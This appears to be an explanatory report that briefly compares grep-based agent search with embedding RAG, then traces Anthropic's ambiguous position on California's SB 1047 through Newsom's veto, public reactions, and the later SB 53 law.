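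Agents have done more to displace the method, especially in programming. An agent can search for an exact string with a tool such as grep, open the files it finds, and search again using what it has learned. An agent that opens the ACME filing can read the company's name at the top. Boris Cherny of Anthropic has said that early versions of Claude Code used RAG with a local vector database, but that this kind of search worked better, according to AI Engineer (2026). *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found none that used vector-based RAG to search code.

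The evidence outside programming is thinner. In *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and Lumer, 2026), agents answered 116 questions about long conversation histories, generally more accurately with grep than with embeddings. Results also depended heavily on the software that ran the agent. This effect can be large. In *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026), with the same 150 questions and the same underlying model, one file-searching agent scored 86.3 and another 43.9, while a single BM25 search scored 82.1.

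Embeddings can also be useful to agents. Rogut (2026), in *RAG is dead, right??*, cites a finding by Cursor, the code editor, that semantic search improved the accuracy of answers by 12.5 percent on average. Rogut works for a search company, but his argument about cost is good. An agent that explores files has to read them again for each question, whereas indexing does much of that work once. Preparing an index for a dollar or so per million tokens can still be cheaper when thousands of employees consult a large archive that changes slowly.

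## Anthropic's position on SB 1047 up to the governor's veto

Newsom had three weeks in September 2024 to decide on SB 1047. Lazzaro (2024) explained in *California Governor's desk overflows with AI bills* that a California bill becomes law if the governor neither signs nor vetoes it, so Newsom had to veto SB 1047 to stop it.

Anthropic appears to have made no new public statement on the bill between its August letter and the veto. On the day of the veto, Fortune still used that letter to describe the company's position.

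Some Anthropic employees supported the bill more openly than the company did. On September 9, more than 110 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, published a statement supporting it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* put the number at around 120. The signatories included Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google, and Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI for Anthropic that May. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* also lists Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder.

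The signatories warned that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure easier. They called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and put reasonable safeguards in place. In August, Anthropic had similarly told Newsom that the bill's burden on companies like itself was feasible. But the employees backed the bill outright, which Anthropic had not done. They signed as individuals, so the statement does not indicate the company's position.

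### Newsom's doubts

On September 17, Newsom discussed the bill on stage with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, at the company's Dreamforce conference in San Francisco. He worried about its "outsized impact" and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". Open-source AI developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download and modify. They cannot recall a model after release, and many feared liability for what others did with it. The bill's supporters thought the summer's amendments had largely dealt with this problem, according to *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024).

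Newsom also said he was weighing which risks of AI were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. He described some of the other AI bills on his desk as "more surgical", according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). He said of California's lead in AI, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." Traders on the prediction market Polymarket responded by cutting the bill's chances from 46 to 20 percent that day, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*.

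Newsom may not have made up his mind by then. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*, that he had stood backstage at an AI conference and listened to two leaders in the field argue over whether he should sign. Days before the veto, he called SB 1047 the kind of bill where the decision depends on "who the last person on the call was". He may have been joking, but if he was that undecided, a plain request to sign from a leading AI developer could have mattered in late September. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House.

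### The veto message

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on September 29. He began his message to the Senate by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He said the central question was whether regulation should depend on how much money and computation went into a model or on the system's actual risks.

Newsom gave two reasons for rejecting model size as the test. Smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, or more so, and a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". Large models often do harmless work, yet the bill would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". He thought a law should consider whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data.

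Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted" and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. But he wanted any law to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of how AI systems and their capabilities are developing, and he did not think SB 1047 was.

The point about smaller models has some merit. Developers can train a small model on a large one's outputs, which is called distillation, so dangerous abilities can become cheaper to build over time. The bill's $100 million training-cost threshold could only rise with inflation, so a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train from scratch would have stayed outside the law. This gap is a good reason to amend the bill, but it doesn't justify leaving the largest models unregulated as well.

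The argument about "basic functions" is weaker. SB 1047 placed its main duties on the developer of a model, so a shop that used the model to answer customers' questions would not have had to write a safety plan. Regulating AI by where it is used also fits the bill's purpose badly. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can ask a general-purpose chatbot, and no regulator will have classed that conversation as a high-risk deployment. Only the developer can make the model refuse, as Anthropic had argued in July when it compared AI models with laptops.

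### How the message compares with the August letter

Parts of the veto message resemble the August letter closely.

| Issue | Anthropic, August 21 | Newsom, September 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of reducing catastrophic risk | "in a state of rapid evolution" | "rapidly evolving" |
| What regulation needs | To be "very adaptable" | "Adaptability is critical" |
| Acting without Congress | Justified, because Congress would probably be too slow | "may well be warranted" |
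| Federal AI Safety Institute | California can use its guidance | Its guidance is a model of evidence-based work |
| Regulating by model size | Acceptable, since it largely spares smaller companies | Wrong test |
| Action before any harm | Wary of overreach by the state | Wants "proactive guardrails" |
| SB 1047 | Benefits likely outweigh costs | Vetoed |

Almost everyone in the debate, including the bill's supporters, said that AI was changing quickly and that rules had to keep up. Newsom could have picked up these phrases from any of them, so the shared language doesn't show that Anthropic influenced him.

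Anthropic and Newsom both considered the science immature. Anthropic therefore wanted a law that required companies to have a safety plan but let them decide its contents, and it judged that SB 1047 came close enough. Newsom instead wanted more research before the state settled on a law.

Anthropic and Newsom disagreed about the bill's size thresholds. Anthropic acknowledged the long debate over them but was satisfied that they would cover "large frontier labs" and mostly exempt smaller developers. Newsom considered this focus on large developers a central defect. He also sounded more supportive of early intervention than Anthropic, which had spent the summer trying to limit what the state could do before a disaster. Newsom wrote that safeguards had to be in place before one occurred.

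### Reactions to the veto

Few people believed that Newsom had vetoed the bill because it left out smaller models. Critics replied that no one in the debate had asked to regulate smaller models. Opponents had mostly complained that the bill would hurt start-ups and academics, and Newsom himself had worried about open-source developers twelve days earlier. Mowshowitz thought Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a broader bill. He quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who saw good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, such as keeping costs low for small companies. He also quoted Michael Cohen, who noted that Newsom could have asked Wiener for a broader bill at any point, or signed this one and extended it later.

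Senator Scott Wiener told KQED, for *California Blinks*, that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill was in the legislature. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

Some of the bill's opponents were just as sceptical. Techdirt's *Gavin Newsom Vetoes Terrible AI Bill 1047, But Brace For Something Worse* dismissed the explanation as public relations. A coalition had urged a veto in an August letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), and had objected to regulating model development at all. Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", though he had just criticised the bill for exempting small models.

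Newsom's position is more coherent than these replies suggest. Someone who wants to regulate how AI is used can consistently believe that the state should leave open-source developers alone but control a small model that runs part of the power grid. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who had opposed the bill, believed Newsom when he said he wanted more regulation. This alarmed Ball, because rules on every use of AI could burden far more businesses than SB 1047 would have.

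Google and OpenAI thanked the governor, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*. Mowshowitz found no major movement in the share prices of large technology companies on September 17 or on the first trading day after the veto. The lack of movement is decent evidence against the direst predictions about the bill, particularly for Nvidia, whose chip sales depend on the whole industry's growth. It is weaker evidence about the costs to the few developers that the bill covered.

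Those developers could still be held liable after the veto. Kohler and Klaus pointed out that ordinary tort law already required developers to take reasonable care not to harm others. The bill would have let California check that they did so, through published safety plans, audits, incident reports and fines. In August, Anthropic had praised the published plans more than any other part of the bill.

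Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, posted a statement on the day of the veto calling the final bill "not perfect" but "a promising first step". He said the core of the bill was to make developers write serious safety policies and to have some way of checking that they follow them, and he called this "a prerequisite for building a large and thriving AI industry". He welcomed Newsom's view that many people would need to work out the rules together, and promised that Anthropic would seek a consensus the following year.

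Clark did not criticise the veto. Mowshowitz read his statement as diplomacy and thought that was the right approach for someone in Clark's job. Even so, the statement was more favourable to the bill than the August letter, which had expressed uncertainty. It would have been more useful to the bill's supporters if it had come a week earlier.

### Whether Anthropic supported the bill

News outlets described Anthropic's position on SB 1047 differently. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported that the company had "announced its support". Axios also reported cautious support, while Bloomberg listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters but added that it "fell short of a full endorsement". Fortune's *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported that Anthropic had declined to explicitly support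 or oppose the final version. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, incorrectly reported that Anthropic ultimately thought the bill's core aims would hinder innovation. Anthropic had in fact told Newsom that the amendments had "greatly reduced" its concerns about innovation.

The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, wrote in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that Anthropic believed the bill was "good on balance". This is a fair summary of the August letter, but it leaves out the letter's doubts. The sponsors mentioned Anthropic in a separate sentence after the list of the bill's supporters, alongside people who had "praised" the bill.

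Mikhail Samin argues that the August letter was not a letter of support. In Sacramento, organisations state their position in the subject line, and lobbying guides recommend this because the governor's staff sort letters by subject line. Anthropic's subject line, "RE: SB 1047 (Wiener)", stated no position. The company evidently knew the convention, because it had labelled its July letter "Support if Amended".

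Samin is right about this. In the body of the letter, Anthropic wrote that it hoped to help "inform your decision" and set out the pros and cons, as an adviser would. The subject line probably made little difference to what Newsom knew, since a letter from the head of a leading AI company was unlikely to go unread. But it let Anthropic truthfully tell anyone who disliked the bill that the company had never formally supported it.

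His account of what happened inside the company is harder to assess because it rests on unnamed sources. Samin alleges that Anthropic's leaders at first told staff that a patchwork of state laws would be terrible and that only federal legislation was worth pursuing. He says that staff objected, and that the company softened its opposition and sent the July letter but privately kept trying to kill the bill. As evidence of this attempt, he publicly cites the July amendments, which had an obvious alternative purpose and did not stop the bill from passing.

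Parts of the story are plausible. Anthropic has since said that it prefers federal law to a patchwork of state rules, and the September 9 statement shows that some of its staff supported the bill more strongly than the company did. Neither fact shows that staff pressure changed its policy. Samin also suggests that Anthropic fought the customer checks for Amazon's sake. This is possible, but Samin infers it from Amazon's being both a major investor in Anthropic and a cloud provider that would have had to carry out the checks.

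Dario Amodei later described Anthropic's position as more favorable to the bill. In November 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Anthropic had felt quite positive about the bill after the amendments, though it still had some drawbacks. This is consistent with the August letter, but he said it after the veto, when praising the bill carried no risk.

In July, Anthropic committed to supporting the bill only if legislators made all of its proposed amendments. They left out several, including a longer deadline for incident reports, so Anthropic didn't break a promise by withholding its support. But it could still have supported the bill. By August it had concluded that the bill would probably do more good than harm and that it could accept the costs, and most organisations that reach that view of a bill ask the governor to sign it.

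Anthropic is best described as having approved of SB 1047 without supporting it. Its approval had some value because a company that would have had to obey the law had told the governor it was workable, which undercut the claim that the bill would cripple AI development. Anthropic's silence in September is the strongest evidence against calling this support. Newsom had expressed his doubts in public, Anthropic's own employees had spoken up, and the company still had nearly two weeks to ask him to sign the bill.

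### From the veto to SB 53

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that outside experts would help the state develop "workable guardrails". *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024) named three of them: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had been a prominent opponent of SB 1047 and ran her own AI start-up, as Brice noted. The group nevertheless recommended more transparency from AI developers, and Wiener drew on its work for a new bill, SB 53.

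Anthropic's position on SB 1047 had been open to interpretation, but on September 8, 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that it was "endorsing SB 53", after considering "the lessons learned" from the earlier bill. It still preferred federal law, but wrote that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them. It also protects whistleblowers and lets the Attorney General seek civil penalties, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, the period Anthropic requested in its July 2024 letter, rather than the 72 hours in SB 1047.

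SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in SB 1047, and imposes its main duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom signed SB 53 even though it singles out the largest models and companies, so it is hard to believe that he vetoed SB 1047 because of that feature.

SB 53 is a weaker law than SB 1047 would have been. It doesn't require outside audits or customer checks, it caps fines at $1 million per violation, and it doesn't tie a developer's liability for a catastrophe to the quality of its safety plan. In August 2024 Anthropic had warned that transparency alone might not be enough. A year later it endorsed SB 53, which relied mainly on transparency, after declining to endorse SB 1047, which had stronger incentives. Anthropic seems to have worried more about burdensome rules than weak ones.

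In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).
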